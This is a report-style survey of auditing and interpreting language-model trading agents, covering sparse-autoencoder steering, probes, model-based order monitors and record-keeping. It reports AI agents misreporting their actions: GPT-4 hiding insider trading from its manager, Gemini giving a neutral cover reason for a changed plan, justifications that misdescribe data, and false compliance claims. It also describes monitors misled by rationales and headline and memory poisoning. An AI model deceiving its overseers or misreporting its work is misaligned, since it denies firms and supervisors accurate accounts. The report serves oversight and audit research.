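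Firms are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy to make a system easier to understand. Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals between April and November 2025 and found that they put accuracy and legal compliance first. The interviewees saw an inaccurate system as a liability, however easy it was to understand. Once a system met those requirements, ease of understanding helped determine whether people trusted and used it.

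A model with a simple form is not necessarily readable. If a linear model receives two identical price feeds, it can give the first a weight of 50 and the second a weight of −42. It will make the same forecasts as a model that uses only the first feed with a weight of 8, but anyone who reads the weights will think that a higher price on the second feed lowers the forecast. If the first feed freezes while the price rises by 1, the forecast will be 50 points too low. A linear model with 200 overlapping inputs may be no easier to understand than a neural network, so a firm that wants a readable model has to reduce the number of inputs and remove near-duplicates.

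## Reading and steering the inside of a financial language model

A trading firm cannot reduce a language model to a few readable inputs, as it can with a price forecast. Feature attribution could score each word of a news story, but it would not show how the model combined the words. Some researchers therefore examine the model's intermediate calculations. They look for patterns that match ideas such as debt or risk aversion, then change those patterns to see whether the output changes.

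The most detailed financial example is *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (Chen, Didisheim and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026). It examines Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with about nine billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Google has published the model's weights, so anyone can inspect its calculations.

### From text to concepts

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which adds to its values. Researchers call this list the residual stream, and in Gemma-2-9B it holds 3,584 numbers for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

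A model has to represent far more than 3,584 concepts, so it spreads each concept over many numbers, and each number contributes to many concepts. A concept therefore corresponds to a direction, a particular combination of increases and decreases across the list of numbers.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that searches for these directions. Its encoder turns the residual stream r into a much longer list z, whose entries are called features:

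z = f(Wₑr + bₑ)

Its decoder then tries to rebuild the original list:

r̂ = W_d z + b_d

Wₑ and W_d are tables of weights, bₑ and b_d are lists of constants, and f sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise:

‖r − r̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt list. The second counts the features that are not zero, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to describe any text with only a few features, which tends to give each feature a narrower meaning. Column j of W_d is the direction that feature j adds to the residual stream. The language model stays the same throughout.

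Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder with 131,072 features that Google DeepMind had already trained. Most of the features had nothing to do with finance. To find those that did, they listed 46 economic topics, had a GPT model write short phrases about each in the style of a financial journalist, and recorded which features activated. They assigned each feature to the topic that activated it most strongly and specifically, and kept 7,278 features.

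### A small example of steering

Steering means adding a multiple α of a feature's direction to the residual stream while the model is running:

r_steer = r + αdⱼ

Suppose the residual stream, r, has only two numbers, and the model has to choose between a share fund and government bonds. After the model reads the question, r is (3, 1). The risk-aversion feature has the direction (−0.6, 0.8). The encoder calculates the feature's activation as −0.6 times the first number in r, plus 0.8 times the second, plus 1.5, and sets any negative result to zero. Here the activation is 0.5. The later layers subtract the second number in r from the first to get the log-odds of choosing shares. The result is 2, which is a probability of 88%.

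| α | Residual stream | Risk-aversion activation | Log-odds of shares | Probability of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (3.6, 0.2) | 0 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0 | (3.0, 1.0) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 88% |
| 1 | (2.4, 1.8) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 65% |
| 2 | (1.8, 2.6) | 2.5 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 3 | (1.2, 3.4) | 3.5 | −2.2 | 10% |

Adding the direction makes the model more cautious, and subtracting it makes the model bolder. Real layers are more complicated, and Gemma stopped producing coherent text at extreme values of α.

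The example also shows how to estimate a feature's effect without steering. Each extra unit of activation lowers the log-odds by 1.4, and the activation is 0.5, so the risk-aversion feature contributes about −0.7 to the log-odds of the choice. Chen and colleagues made this calculation for every feature and token and added up the results by topic.

### Forecasts, preferences and news

In their first test, Gemma read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and predicted how each would affect 14 economic variables. Different topics contributed most to different forecasts. Corporate finance made up 61% of the total contribution to forecasts of business investment, while bond-market and macroeconomic topics contributed most to forecasts of corporate bond rates. When the researchers asked the model which topics mattered, its answers did not significantly match the internal contributions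 for four of the 14 variables.

One of Gemma's forecasts, for the three-month Treasury bill rate, was badly wrong. Its correlation with professional forecasters' predictions was −0.40, mainly because Gemma predicted a rise during the 2008 crisis. The model's justification was that investors would rush to buy safe Treasury bills, but such buying would push the rate down. The researchers strengthened a feature linked to quantitative easing (large-scale bond buying by central banks), and the model then predicted a fall and cited central bank rate cuts. But they chose this feature after seeing the error, so the test does not show that a firm would have known to choose it in 2008. The data also end before the steep rate rises of 2022, when constantly steering the model towards expecting cuts might have done harm.

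The second test compared steering with prompting. Gemma chose between US Treasuries and a fund tracking the S&P 500. As the researchers strengthened the risk-aversion feature, the probability of choosing Treasuries rose smoothly. When they told the model to be 10%, 20% or 30% more risk-averse, the probability jumped. The instruction also affected other topics, in one case about half as much as it affected risk aversion.

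These side effects could lead to a bad decision. Given two equally risky projects worth $12 million and $7 million, a risk-averse investor should still take the first. When the instructions to avoid risk were strong enough, Gemma switched to the second, but steering never changed its choice. This is good evidence against relying on a prompt to set an agent's appetite for risk. The evidence that steering avoids such side effects is weaker, because steering adds a single feature's direction by design and the researchers tried only two questions of this kind.

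The test closest to trading used 2.1 million overnight Reuters alerts about US companies from 2015 to 2024. Gemma classified 67.6% of them as good news, although only 48.7% came before a rise in the share price during the next session. The strongest steering against a positive-sentiment feature cut the proportion classified as good news to 58.4%. A simulated portfolio that bought the companies with good news and bet against the rest had a Sharpe ratio of 4.24 without steering and 4.51 with it. Telling the model to be less optimistic made it classify almost nothing as good news.

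The gain from steering is small. The researchers scaled their portfolios to 10% annual volatility, so an extra 0.27 on the Sharpe ratio adds 2.7 percentage points of return a year, or about one basis point a day. A slight difference in trading costs could cancel that gain, and the paper reports no deduction for costs. The researchers also tried several steering strengths on the same data, which overstates the best result, although the results changed smoothly with strength, which makes pure luck less likely.

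### Earnings calls, headlines and charts

Chen and colleagues also used all 7,278 features as inputs to a separate forecasting model, a simple regression that predicted share returns. The resulting portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 5.22, compared with 3.67 when the same method used the language model's final-layer numbers. The ratios fell to 1.99 and 1.55 when they weighted companies by market value, which means that much of the profit came from smaller companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade.

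In *SAE-FiRE*, Zhang, Liu and Du (2025) used features to predict whether large US companies' next earnings would beat or miss analysts' forecasts. They ran 9,324 transcripts of earnings calls through two Gemma models, added up each feature's activations over the whole call, kept the most useful features and fitted a regression. They trained it on calls from 2012 and 2013 and tested it on calls from late 2014.

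They measured success by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random beat above a random miss. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. SAE-FiRE scored 0.668 on the larger model with 4,500 features. The best score from ordinary final-layer numbers was 0.634, on the smaller model, where SAE-FiRE scored 0.657. All of these scores are modest improvements on guessing.

Part of the advantage in both studies may come from the choice of layer rather than from sparse features. Both took their best features from a middle layer and compared them with numbers from the final layer. Zhang and colleagues found that features from a middle layer predicted better than those from a late one, by 0.657 to 0.635. A fairer comparison would use the same layer for both. A regression on 4,500 features is also hard to interpret. Some of the top features concerned urban environments and scientific measurements,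 and it is unclear why these would predict earnings.

Tatsat and Shater (2025), who work at Barclays but wrote in a personal capacity, tried several interpretability methods on trading and credit examples in *Beyond the Black Box*. They believed their paper was the first of its kind in finance, although *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (2024) had already applied the general approach to financial services. In one experiment, they used Gemma-2B's internal features to predict from headlines whether a share would rise or fall. This produced an easy-to-follow decision tree in which features for financial terms pointed to falls, and features for market news and ticker symbols pointed to rises. They report no accuracy score, so the experiment illustrates the method but doesn't show that it works.

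The steering experiment has clearer results. Gemma-2B rated statements about companies' financial health on a five-point scale, and people had already rated the same statements. Strengthening a credit-risk feature raised the number of "very positive" statements the model rated correctly from 654 to 953. Most of the gain came from statements it had previously rated "somewhat positive". A general push towards stronger ratings could have produced some of this improvement. Steering by the same amount along a random direction would have tested this.

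The method also works on models that do not process language. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a model that turns each stock chart into a list of 384 numbers. To avoid using future information, the researchers used only data from earlier years to choose features related to returns, and kept 30 of 16,384.

### A check before the order leaves

A trading firm could use these readings as the sensor in a feedback control. Suppose an agent drafts an order to buy $5 million of a company's shares. Before the order goes out, software reads a few features, such as risk aversion, and compares each with its range in the firm's testing. If a reading is far outside that range, a soft block holds the order for monitoring staff. The ordinary checks on price and size still apply.

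Reading a feature would rarely add a noticeable delay. For Gemma-2-9B, it takes 3,584 multiplications per token, a tiny fraction of the billions the model itself performs. Most of the delay comes from the model. Xia and colleagues put the response time of even light language models at hundreds of milliseconds, so the check suits agents that trade over minutes or days.

Firms could use a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise one particular thing in a model's activations. Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, tested probes on four open-weight models that set prices in a simulated market. They manipulated the agent in some runs and not in others, then trained each probe on most of the runs and tested it on the rest. In all eleven comparisons, a simple linear probe separated the manipulated runs from the normal ones perfectly.

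But the probes did not show which runs led to harmful prices. Lee and Park measured the effect of each manipulation on firms' profits, as a multiple of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The effect ranged from 0.16 to 3.69. In four of the eleven comparisons it was below 0.5, their threshold for a successful attack, yet the probes scored just as well in those four. A firm that halted trading whenever such a probe went off would sometimes stop an agent whose prices had barely changed.

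A perfect score in a small test does not rule out false alarms. Each comparison included 20 normal runs, and a probe that raises no false alarms in 20 runs could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The probes had also learned from examples of the same manipulations they were tested on, so the results do not show that they would catch a new one.

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for probes in general, high accuracy does not show that a signal affects the model's decisions. Steering can help to settle whether it does, by changing the signal and checking whether the trading order changes as a result.

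### Correcting an agent without retraining it

Steering could also correct an agent that takes too much risk, and the firm could undo the correction at once by setting α back to zero. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), unsteered agents began to prefer a gamble to a safe payment when the prize reached about 125 tokens, the game's currency. Moderate steering towards risk lowered this threshold to about 75 tokens, and stronger steering lowered it to between 65 and 70. Steering had less of an advantage over prompting for changing how generous the agents were.

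*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering one model moved its probability of choosing a particular task from about 1% to 99%. Steering in a random direction by the same amount had no effect, so the result did not come from disturbing the model in general. The model was choosing between tasks rather than investments, but the size of the effect shows why a firm should limit the steering strength α as carefully as it limits the size of an order.

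The main risk of steering is side effects. In the two-number example, suppose another feature, expected profit growth, is measured by the first number alone. Steering with α = 2 would lower it from 3 to 1.8, even though nothing about the company had changed. One answer is to steer only when needed. *Mind Your Own Role* (2026) warns that constant steering can interfere with behaviour that needs no correction, and describes methods that first check the model's activations to decide whether to steer. A trading firm could steer its agent only when the risk-aversion reading fell below a set level, but errors in the reading would then lead to errors in the correction.

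Tatsat and Shater argue that steering takes fewer resources than retraining, which can require thousands of labelled examples. Steering does take less computing, but a firm would still have to test the steered model as it would any other material change.

### What the readings can miss

The most basic limit is access, because many firms rent language models from suppliers that do not share the weights or activations. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, rank inspection of a model's internals well above the agent's own account as audit evidence. They also warn that suppliers can update a hosted model, so the version a firm validated may not be the one that is running. After an update, the firm would have to check whether its probes and directions still work.

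Supporters can reply that open models and ready-made autoencoders are increasingly available, and that a supplier could run the monitor and share the readings. Chen and colleagues also found that prompting caused abrupt jumps in GPT-5.5, a much larger model than Gemma. This strengthens the case against prompting but does not show that steering works on a model that large.

People also choose the labels. The feature Chen and colleagues used for risk aversion has a broader public label, "avoidance and caution in various contexts", so it might respond to a safety notice as well as to a risky investment. To support their labels, Chen and colleagues steered the model towards each topic and asked it for three economic concepts. Steering towards derivatives produced words such as "option" and "straddle". This confirms that the features affect the model's vocabulary, but a trading control needs stronger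 evidence.

A monitor will also miss concepts that nobody looked for or that the autoencoder did not separate. None of the 46 topics is market manipulation, so an agent could plan to push up a closing price without the topic readings revealing the plan. Even a feature with a convincing label may have little influence. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026) cites work by Hu and colleagues, who tested interpretable features for causal effects and found that many performed poorly.

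All the trading results above come from historical data or simulations. Evidence from live trading suggests that it may be better to check the software and settings around a model before its internals. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covered six months of trading by two groups of agents and found that this software and these settings shaped the agents' behaviour more than the models' reasoning did. One setting fixed the agents' leverage while market volatility varied by a factor of 5.7, and a probe could not have detected this problem because the setting was outside the model. A simple rule that closed positions at preset gains or losses did better than every discretionary exit policy the researchers measured.

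## When a trading agent's stated reasons are wrong

A firm that rents a language model usually cannot inspect its internal workings, but it can read the text the model produces. Trading agents commonly attach a justification to each order, and some also produce a longer reasoning text before they decide. The model generates these reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing guarantees that they match what caused the order. Ren and colleagues class them as "management representation", an auditing term for claims made by the people being audited.

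### A tip about a merger

In the best-known test, from 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 manage a portfolio at a fictional firm called WhiteStone and pressured it to perform. The agent then received a message about a merger that was not yet public. It could buy shares in one of the companies. Afterwards it had to report the trade to its manager, Amy, and it had no instructions to lie.

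Ren and colleagues report that GPT-4 bought the shares in most runs and usually hid the real reason from Amy. They also varied the instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging illegal trading. The strongest discouragement cut the rate of insider trading to nearly zero. That is a large effect for a few sentences in a prompt, but a firm could not treat it as a hard block. A pre-trade control that rejects orders for shares in restricted companies would stop the purchase whatever the agent wrote, provided someone had put the company on the restricted list.

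An auditor who relied on the agent's report would have accepted a false account of the trade. A saved copy of the agent's inputs would have revealed the tip.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the result shows less about the model than it seems to, because the prompt supplied the role, the goal and the pressure, the model generated its words partly at random, and each earlier step shaped the next. These are fair objections to calling GPT-4 a liar, but they matter less to a compliance officer, because Amy received a false report either way.

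Shkolnikov then rebuilt the scenario with two newer open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He asked the models whether they had received non-public information before the announcement, and measured how strongly each favoured the false answer before it picked one. This preference was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the prompt stated that Amy knew nothing about the tip than when it stated that she already knew. The effect varied greatly with the wording of the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively worded questions, but 8 and 1 with negatively worded ones. Still, the models' answers depended partly on whether a false one could mislead anybody, which is hard to attribute to random error.

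The experiment did not measure how often newer models trade on the tip. *When Agents Collude* (2026), which tests a way to train deception out of groups of agents, uses the same scenario to measure the proportion of runs in which an agent buys the fictional share.

Another of Shkolnikov's experiments is relevant to investigators who question an agent about a past trade. Shkolnikov showed both models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run was identical up to that point, so the model could not have settled on different options in different runs. Yet when Shkolnikov asked which option it had chosen, its answers ranged across all ten. Once the transcript contained a choice, the models kept to it and gave explanations that fitted it, whichever option it was.

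If an investigator asks on Friday why an agent bought on Tuesday, the agent may generate a new explanation to fit the trade. A reason the firm logged before the order is better evidence because the completed trade could not have influenced it, but that reason can still be wrong.

### Real money and a confidence score

In October 2025, the research company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures without human intervention in a live contest called Alpha Arena. Every two or three minutes, each model received market data and the state of its account, then returned its decision with a short justification, a confidence score from 0 to 1 and an exit plan.

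Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces one trade in detail. On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 with a confidence of 0.72. The figures in its justification match the data in the prompt, but some of the descriptions do not.

| Claim in the justification | Data in the prompt |
|---|---|
| The price was "breaking above consolidation zone" | The price was $107,983, below the $108,108 it had reached 12 minutes earlier |
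| The price was "well above" its recent average | It was 0.2% above |
| A momentum index showed "recovery from oversold" | The lowest reading listed was 35.8, and traders usually call a reading below 30 oversold |

The justification also leaves out the size of the trade. The position was worth about $67,000 in an account of $10,259, so a 1% fall in bitcoin would have cost about 6.5% of the account. The price reached the model's profit target less than 16 hours later. A reviewer who checked only the result, or only the numbers in the justification, would have approved the trade.

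The confidence score is easier to test than the agent's written reasons, once a firm decides what the score means. Suppose 0.72 is the probability that the price reaches the profit target, $3,018 above the current price, before it falls to the stop-loss level, $1,622 below. If the price moved by chance, that probability would be 1,622 ÷ (1,622 + 3,018), or 35%. Over 20 similar trades, an agent with accurate confidence scores would reach the target about 14 times and an agent with no skill about seven times, so a firm could tell them apart fairly soon.

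Nof1 did not publish a test of this kind. It reported during the contest that Qwen3 Max routinely stated the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, and that the pattern "appears decoupled from actual trading performance". The final standings complicate that remark. According to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, Qwen3 Max came first with $12,231 and GPT-5 last with $4,126. (Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, slightly more than this balance implies.)

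If confidence were unrelated to results, the most confident of six models would finish first and the least confident last about once in 30 contests. But this was a single contest of just over two weeks, and Qwen also took the largest positions, which magnify both good and bad luck. Comparing models also doesn't show what a firm needs to know, which is whether its own agent's high-confidence trades do better than its low-confidence ones.

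In KalshiBench, a test described by Ren and colleagues, leading models estimated the probability of events that happened after their training data ended. Every model was overconfident, and extra reasoning made the problem worse. Overconfidence matters more when it affects the size of an order, as in Alpha Arena, where Nof1 tied position size to the model's confidence score. It then makes positions too large, so a firm should set the maximum position without reference to that score.

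The clearest mismatch between visible and internal reasoning came from a trial version of the contest, not the live season. Nof1 had temporarily barred Gemini 2.5 Flash from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model's internal reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. The model then set a new trading plan, gave a neutral reason for the change in the one-line field that Nof1 could see, and went back to holding. Anyone who read only that line would have thought that the model's view of the market had changed. The actions alone looked odd, but the internal reasoning showed why the model had set a new plan.

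An agent made to write out a risk will not necessarily act on it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* describes an attempt to make live agents calculate how far the price could move before the exchange forcibly closed their position. The agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but those positions were the same size as the others. The exchange later forcibly closed 5.8% of the positions with a stated distance, against 1.2% of those without one. The paper's explanation is that agents tended to state the distance when they were about to trade aggressively.

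The same agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not listed, although market conditions for the two were statistically identical. A justification citing strong momentum could have been true of both assets, and would not have explained why the agent chose one over the other.

### Claimed and measured inputs

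*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) compared models' claims about their inputs with Shapley values. It tested four small open models on three prediction tasks, none involving trading: whether a Polish company would go bankrupt within a year, whether a borrower would repay a loan, and whether a Hong Kong finance worker's licence would lapse within a month.

For each numerical input, the researchers asked the model whether its effect on the prediction would be positive, neutral or negative. They then calculated Shapley values for 250 cases per task and checked whether each input's Shapley value rose or fell as the input increased. The table shows how often the claimed direction matched the measured one, averaged over the three tasks. A model that guessed would be right 33% of the time.

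| Model | Direction only | Direction with a written rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46% | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 29% | 37% |

Two of the models did worse than guessing before the researchers asked for a rationale, and one of them still did afterwards. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged an input by its name. A word like "profit" suggests a good outcome, regardless of how the model uses the number. They propose replacing the names with labels such as f1 and f2 to reduce this bias.

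Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question. In the bankruptcy task, a "positive" effect meant a higher chance of bankruptcy, but a model could easily have taken it to mean good news for the company. That would help explain why, with a rationale, average agreement was 52% for loans, where the positive outcome was repayment, but 36% for bankruptcies and 40% for lapsed licences. The measured directions are also rough, because a single direction cannot describe an input whose effect depends on other inputs, such as volatility in the Amsterdam firm's network.

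The models were also poor at the tasks, with average AUC scores between 0.53 and 0.64, and the researchers asked about each input in general, not about a particular decision. So the study is good evidence that small models cannot reliably describe their own habits, but weaker evidence that a leading model would misstate its reason for one trade. A firm could run the same comparison on its own agent, but this would take many calls to the model. Explaining one loan decision with 21 inputs took about 440 calls, which at two seconds each is about 15 minutes if they run one after another.

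### One model checks another's orders

Since people cannot read every justification, a firm might have a second model review the agent's orders. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated market where ordinary code checks each order against the rules, so the correct verdict on every order is known.

One order shows why the monitor's job is difficult. Under rules modelled on mainland China's, trades had to be within 10% of the previous close of $102.30, so the upper limit was $112.53. The price had reached $118.10. The trading agent, built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote that the rise was far beyond the 10% band, placed an order to sell 900 shares at that price anyway, and declared that the order complied with all the rules. The code rejected the order. Because the agent had stated the relevant rule and fact correctly, a hurried reader could conclude that it had checked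 the order.

The researchers took 128 orders that the code had rejected and 128 that it had accepted, and asked four newer models whether each should go through. The table shows how often each monitor approved a rejected order.

| Monitor | Order, rules and account | Plus the trader's rationale | Plus rationale and an instruction to check | Plus rationale and the code's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
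| Claude Fable | 6.3% | 14.8% | 1.6% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 0.9% |

Claude Fable wrongly approved eight of the 128 orders that should have been rejected (6.25%) when it did not see the rationale, and 19 (14.84%) when it did. When it was also instructed to check the order against the cash, holdings, price limits and other figures, it wrongly approved two (1.56%). It never blocked a valid order in these comparisons, so it had not become stricter with all orders.

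The basic prompt had already told every monitor to treat the rationale only as a claim to check. That general warning was not enough for Claude Fable, but a list of specific checks was. The other three monitors showed no clear effect from either the rationale or the checking instruction, since the 95% confidence intervals included or touched zero. Because a clear effect appeared in only one of the four models, it may not generalize, and a firm should test its own monitor with and without the trader's text.

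All the wrong approvals concerned cash, holdings or borrowing limits, which ordinary code can check with arithmetic, reliably and far more cheaply than a model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 14.2% of the orders the code had rejected, even when the prompt included that rejection. A model-based monitor can add a soft block, but letting it replace or overrule a hard block would be a mistake.

Monitors might be more useful for patterns that a simple rule cannot define. Luo and colleagues also asked the four models to find five kinds of manipulation, including spoofing, in artificial trading records. They measured success by F1, which is high only when a monitor catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The best model scored 70.9%, about the same as hand-written rules (70.0%) and well below a simple regression (89.2%). The regression had the advantage of training on 900 labelled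 examples from the generator that produced the test records.

The models also relied on account names. When the researchers replaced names that hinted at an account's role with neutral ones, the scores fell by 8 to 18 points, although the trades were the same. Real manipulators do not label their accounts, so the lower scores better indicate how these monitors would perform in practice.

### From a lead to evidence

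Some practitioners still see value in reasoning text. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that one member of the group, which the Bank runs with the FCA, argued that language models can offer traceability. The member said that tracking their reasoning could help to assess how decisions have evolved while a firm develops a model. This argument did not concern auditing trades, and the minutes do not represent either authority's policy.

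The experiments give this view some support. Gemini's internal reasoning showed why it had changed its plan. Claude Fable's best result without the code's decision also came when it had the trader's rationale and checked each claim in it, so the rationale may have pointed to things worth checking. This is uncertain because no experiment tested the checking instruction without the rationale.

As with traders' messages in the Jane Street case, suspicious text is stronger evidence of misconduct than innocent text is of proper conduct. Suppose ten of an agent's 1,000 trades rest on inside information, and its reasoning mentions this in four of them. Suppose the reasoning also looks suspicious in five of the 990 legitimate trades. A reviewer who investigates all nine suspicious trades will find misconduct in four, or 44%, compared with 1% of trades picked at random. But six of the other 991 trades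 are also improper, so innocent text lowers the chance of misconduct only from 1% to 0.6%.

This makes reasoning text a good trigger for an inquiry, as long as the firm does not also use it to clear trades. The text could become a less reliable trigger over time. Ren and colleagues note that training a model on trading rewards also shapes its reasoning text. If a firm penalised its agent for suspicious wording, the agent might learn to write more carefully without trading any differently. In simulated markets with several agents, reading the text did not reliably reveal collusion.

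A firm can treat an agent's stated reason as evidence after testing it. The simplest test compares the reason with the log of what the agent did. For *AlphaQuanter* (2025), three raters read 50 sets of outputs from each of three trading systems. They scored whether the tools an agent used matched the information it had said it needed, and whether the results from those tools supported its main claims. This kind of test catches invented sources and skipped steps, but it would miss an agent that gathered real evidence for a decision it had made for another reason.

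For that, the firm can change the inputs and run the decision again. Suppose an agent bought shares and cited a strong earnings report, but a merger tip was also among its inputs. The firm runs the decision 100 times with each set of inputs and gets these results:

| Inputs | Purchases in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 85 |
| Without the earnings report | 82 |
| Without the tip | 12 |

The tip drove the purchase, whatever reason the agent gave. If the agent had still bought about 85 times without the tip, the firm would need to test it again with both inputs removed, because either one might have been enough by itself. Like any replay, the test depends on saved inputs and the same model version. It also needs many runs, because the agent's decision may vary by chance from one run to the next.

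Some uses of the agent's text don't require these tests. A false report to a manager is evidence that the manager was misinformed, even if nobody can establish why the model produced it. But a firm that has to explain a trade to its supervisor should not just hand over the agent's justification. Even a reason that passes the tests applies only to that trade, since Nof1 found that seemingly trivial changes to a prompt could alter how its models traded.

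## Reconstructing one trade by a language-model agent

To test an agent's stated reason, a firm needs records that the agent did not write. Ren and colleagues illustrate these records with a hypothetical trade in shares of the chip maker NVIDIA. On day 1, an altered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches a trading agent's news feed. The agent saves to its memory that NVIDIA has good prospects. Because of this belief, it buys 2,000 shares on day 3 and 1,000 on day 5. On day 9, a loss prompts the firm to start a review.

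Neither purchase violated the firm's ordinary controls. The day 5 order kept the position within the 3,000-share limit, and the head of the desk approved it.

### Back to the headline, forward to the orders

The reviewer starts from the loss and traces it to the two purchases. The record of each order lists the memories the agent read before it decided, and both lists include the same belief. The record of that belief shows that the agent wrote it on day 1, after reading the headline. The reviewer then checks the source's own feed and finds that the source never published the headline.

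Next, the reviewer works forward from the headline, searching for every belief that came from it and every order that used one of those beliefs. The search finds the purchases on days 3 and 5 but leaves out a bond trade on day 4. The firm can then withdraw the belief so that it does not lead to another order.

The second fault is that the agent's books do not match the broker's records. The broker filled only 800 of the 1,000 shares on day 5, so the firm owns 2,800 shares, but the agent's books show 3,000. If the agent tried to close the position by selling 3,000, it would sell 200 shares the firm does not own. A daily comparison of the two would have caught this before the review.

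Working forward is often harder than in this example. If an agent loads the same memories for every decision, the search will also link the bond trade to the belief, even if the belief had no effect on it. The search can also miss decisions that left no order. If the agent considered selling on day 6 but held because of the belief, the firm can find that decision only if it also records decisions not to trade. FinCon, a multi-agent design, passes updated beliefs to the agents that need them, so one agent could trade on a headline that only another had read.

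A loss is also an unreliable trigger for a review. The firm might never have reviewed this trade if NVIDIA's shares had risen. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which attackers changed trading agents' decisions, and the median loss from a successful attack was zero.

### What an order record leaves out

The Consolidated Audit Trail would show both purchases but not the headline or the belief. Investigators can usually recover such missing information for a conventional algorithm because someone wrote down its logic, staff check the firm's books every day, and a tested version does the same thing on the same inputs until the firm changes it. Ren and colleagues argue that all three assumptions fail for language-model agents.

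An agent's memory can carry a mistake from one day to the next without affecting the firm's books. Xia and colleagues describe several kinds of memory, including stores that an agent searches for related material. The results depend on the search and on everything the agent has saved so far, so a copy of the memory from day 9 may not show what the agent read on day 5. In TradeTrap, a set of tests that Ren and colleagues describe, tampering with an agent's stored state led to a 61% loss that the risk controls failed to prevent. False memories also persisted into later sessions.

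If the supplier updates the model between day 5 and day 9, a replay will test a different model from the one that placed the order. Even if the version is the same, an agent can make different decisions on identical inputs.

### Grading the records

Ren and colleagues grade evidence much as an auditor would, mainly by how independent it is of the agent. From lowest to highest, the grades are the agent's own account, internal records, tests that rerun or stress the agent, inspection of the model's internals, and confirmation from outside the firm. The table applies these grades to the day 5 order.

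| Record | Contents | Could the agent have written or changed it? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-stamped inputs | The headline, its feed and arrival time; prices up to day 5 | No, if separate software saved them on arrival | Internal; external once checked with the source |
| Retrieved memory | The belief written on day 1 | It wrote the belief but must not be able to edit the log | Internal |
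| Model version and settings | Model, version, prompt template, randomness settings | No, if separate software saved them | Internal |
| Stated reason | The upgrade pointed to a rise; 90% confidence | Yes | Agent's account |
| Intent and authorisation | Buy 1,000 shares; passed the 3,000-share limit | It wrote the intent; separate software ran the check | Internal |
| Human approval | The desk head released the order | No | Internal |
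| Broker's confirmation | 800 shares bought | No | External |
| Replay | The decision rerun on the saved inputs | No, if separate software runs it and saves the results | Rerun |

These grades depend on who controls the storage. If the agent can edit its memory log, the log is no better as evidence than the agent's own account, however detailed. In some designs, the agent can only propose an order, and separate software checks and releases it, which makes authorisation easier to verify.

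High-grade evidence is hard to fake, but it may not answer the reviewer's question. The broker's confirmation is the strongest record in the table, but a reviewer can't learn from it why the agent bought. The approval is useful only if the firm also saved what the desk head saw. If the desk head saw only the agent's argument for buying, the approval shows that someone with authority released the order, but not that anyone checked the headline.

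The firm also needs to save inputs exactly as they arrived. In another experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, altering a single day's headlines with hidden text and look-alike letters cut annual returns by an average of 3.67 percentage points. A reviewer reading the headlines on a screen could easily miss both changes.

Ren and colleagues checked whether published studies recorded five elements needed to reconstruct a decision: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, a link from the order to its intent, the model version and settings, and human intervention. No study recorded more than three. The Alpha Arena contest, for instance, recorded the inputs, the reasoning and the link between order and intent. The count is provisional because one person coded the studies, often from summaries.

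PYMNTS's *FINRA Flags Gaps in Oversight as Gen AI Expands Across Financial Operations* reports that some brokers could not clearly explain which generative AI models they were using or whether they had kept prompts and responses. Firms may still keep better records than researchers, who have little reason to keep what an auditor would need when they are testing a trading idea.

### Rerunning the same decision

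*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested how often agents repeat their decisions. It ran seven models more than 4,700 times on three tasks, each with 50 invented cases. In one task, the agent escalated, investigated or dismissed an alert about a suspicious transaction. In another, it approved, rejected or modified a trade that might break a portfolio's limits. In the third, it decided how to handle an error in financial data.

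The March 2026 version of the paper defined repeatability as the share of cases in which every run ended in the same decision. It reported that leading models were 50–96% repeatable, with varying accuracy. Small models were nearly perfectly repeatable but only 20–42% accurate. No model combined perfect repeatability with high accuracy.

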